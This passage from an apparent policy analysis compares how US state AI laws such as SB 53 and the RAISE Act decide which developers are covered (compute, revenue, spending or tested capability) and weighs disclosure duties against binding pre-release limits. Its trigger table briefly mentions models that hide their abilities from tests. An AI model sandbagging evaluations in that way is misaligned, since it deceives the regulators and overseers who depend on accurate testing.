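SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training a model, and that outsiders can verify. No single trigger does well on all three criteria.

| Trigger | Can the developer apply it before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Only by estimating, unless developers publish it | Developers with efficient methods |
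| Company revenue | Yes | Usually, if the company publishes accounts | Well-funded startups |
| Spending on compute | Roughly | With access to invoices | Developers with cheap chips or efficient methods |
| Measured capability | No | By repeating the tests | Models that nobody tests, or that hide their abilities |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act already use both compute and revenue in their thresholds. The revenue threshold keeps heavy duties away from small companies, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. An AI startup can raise billions and train a very capable model before it has many customers. A trigger based on total research spending would catch such a company. It would also cover everything the company does, including internal models and security, without an argument about each model's compute.

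A bill in Michigan, H.B. 4668, sets two spending thresholds. It would cover developers that spent more than $100 million on compute for their models in the previous 12 months, and would apply to any of their models that cost more than $5 million in compute. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported cost of only $6 million. The experiments that led to it seem to have cost far more. A test of annual spending would count those experiments, which a test based on the final training run would leave out.

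An earlier version of the RAISE Act tried to cover cheap models by naming one technique, *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. It applied to distilled models if the compute cost at least $5 million. Legislators later removed this provision, and CSIS suggests a good reason: it would have missed a small, powerful model made with some other technique. A trigger tied to one technique probably becomes obsolete even faster than one tied to compute.

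Measured capability is closest to what the regulator cares about. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024, he similarly warned that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized ones might prove equally dangerous. But if capability were the only trigger, someone would have to test every model that might qualify, and a developer would not know whether the law applied until it had paid for the training.

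The most practical solution is probably to use compute or spending, which are easy to measure, to decide which developers must run a standard set of capability tests. The results would then determine which developers have further duties. Officials would also need a power like the AI Office's to designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute or spending threshold. The two states already require large developers to define dangerous capabilities for themselves, so the missing step is a common definition.

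### Disclosure only, binding limits, or neither yet

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is strong when nobody knows where a limit should be, because a misplaced limit does more damage than a badly designed reporting requirement. Disclosure also lets developers try different safeguards, so regulators can see which ones work before requiring them.

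Even Ziosi, who supports SB 53's approach, does not think it should be the last step. California still has to develop better ways to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also has to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research, which could leave less time to learn from any report.

People who want binding limits before release worry that reports will come too late. SB 53 allows a developer to publish its risk assessment on the same day as the model, which gives officials no time to read it before release. If the model's harms are irreversible, a report that reveals them afterward can help only with the next model. The theoretical results on hard stops and staged testing support binding limits before release when a mistake could be catastrophic and the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

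The idea has had a mixed reception. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS concluded in 2026 that this "kill switch" had lost support. In September, though, New York's governor said the state could require one. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos led the White House to consider a process in which developers would release models only after showing that the models were safe. The executive order Trump signed in June was much weaker. According to Newsday (2026), it lets the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees.

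The main difficulty with a binding limit is deciding what counts as safe enough. Requiring each model to pass certain tests would distinguish careful developers from careless ones better than a compute ceiling would, if the tests measure the right dangers. Neither the accord nor the state laws have produced such tests, although the internal standards due in January could be a start.

The Trump administration has generally opposed both binding limits and state disclosure laws. A December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome ones. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a light approach that Trump called "self-policing".

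There are reasonable arguments for holding back on regulation. Rules written for today's models may not suit next year's, and developers operating in California, New York and the European Union will soon face different deadlines for reporting the same incident. Each extra report costs money and may give regulators no new information. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. Congress could go further by creating one national system, which would remove the duplication and keep the information.

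Waiting is most valuable when the government learns something in the meantime. Under the accord, the auditors' findings go to company boards. Federal officials may learn more under the June order, but only about models that developers volunteer, and outsiders cannot easily judge how well the process works. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews, which the administration had kept confidential. If officials want better evidence before they set binding rules, they need a dependable way to collect it, but the federal government currently relies on companies' consent.
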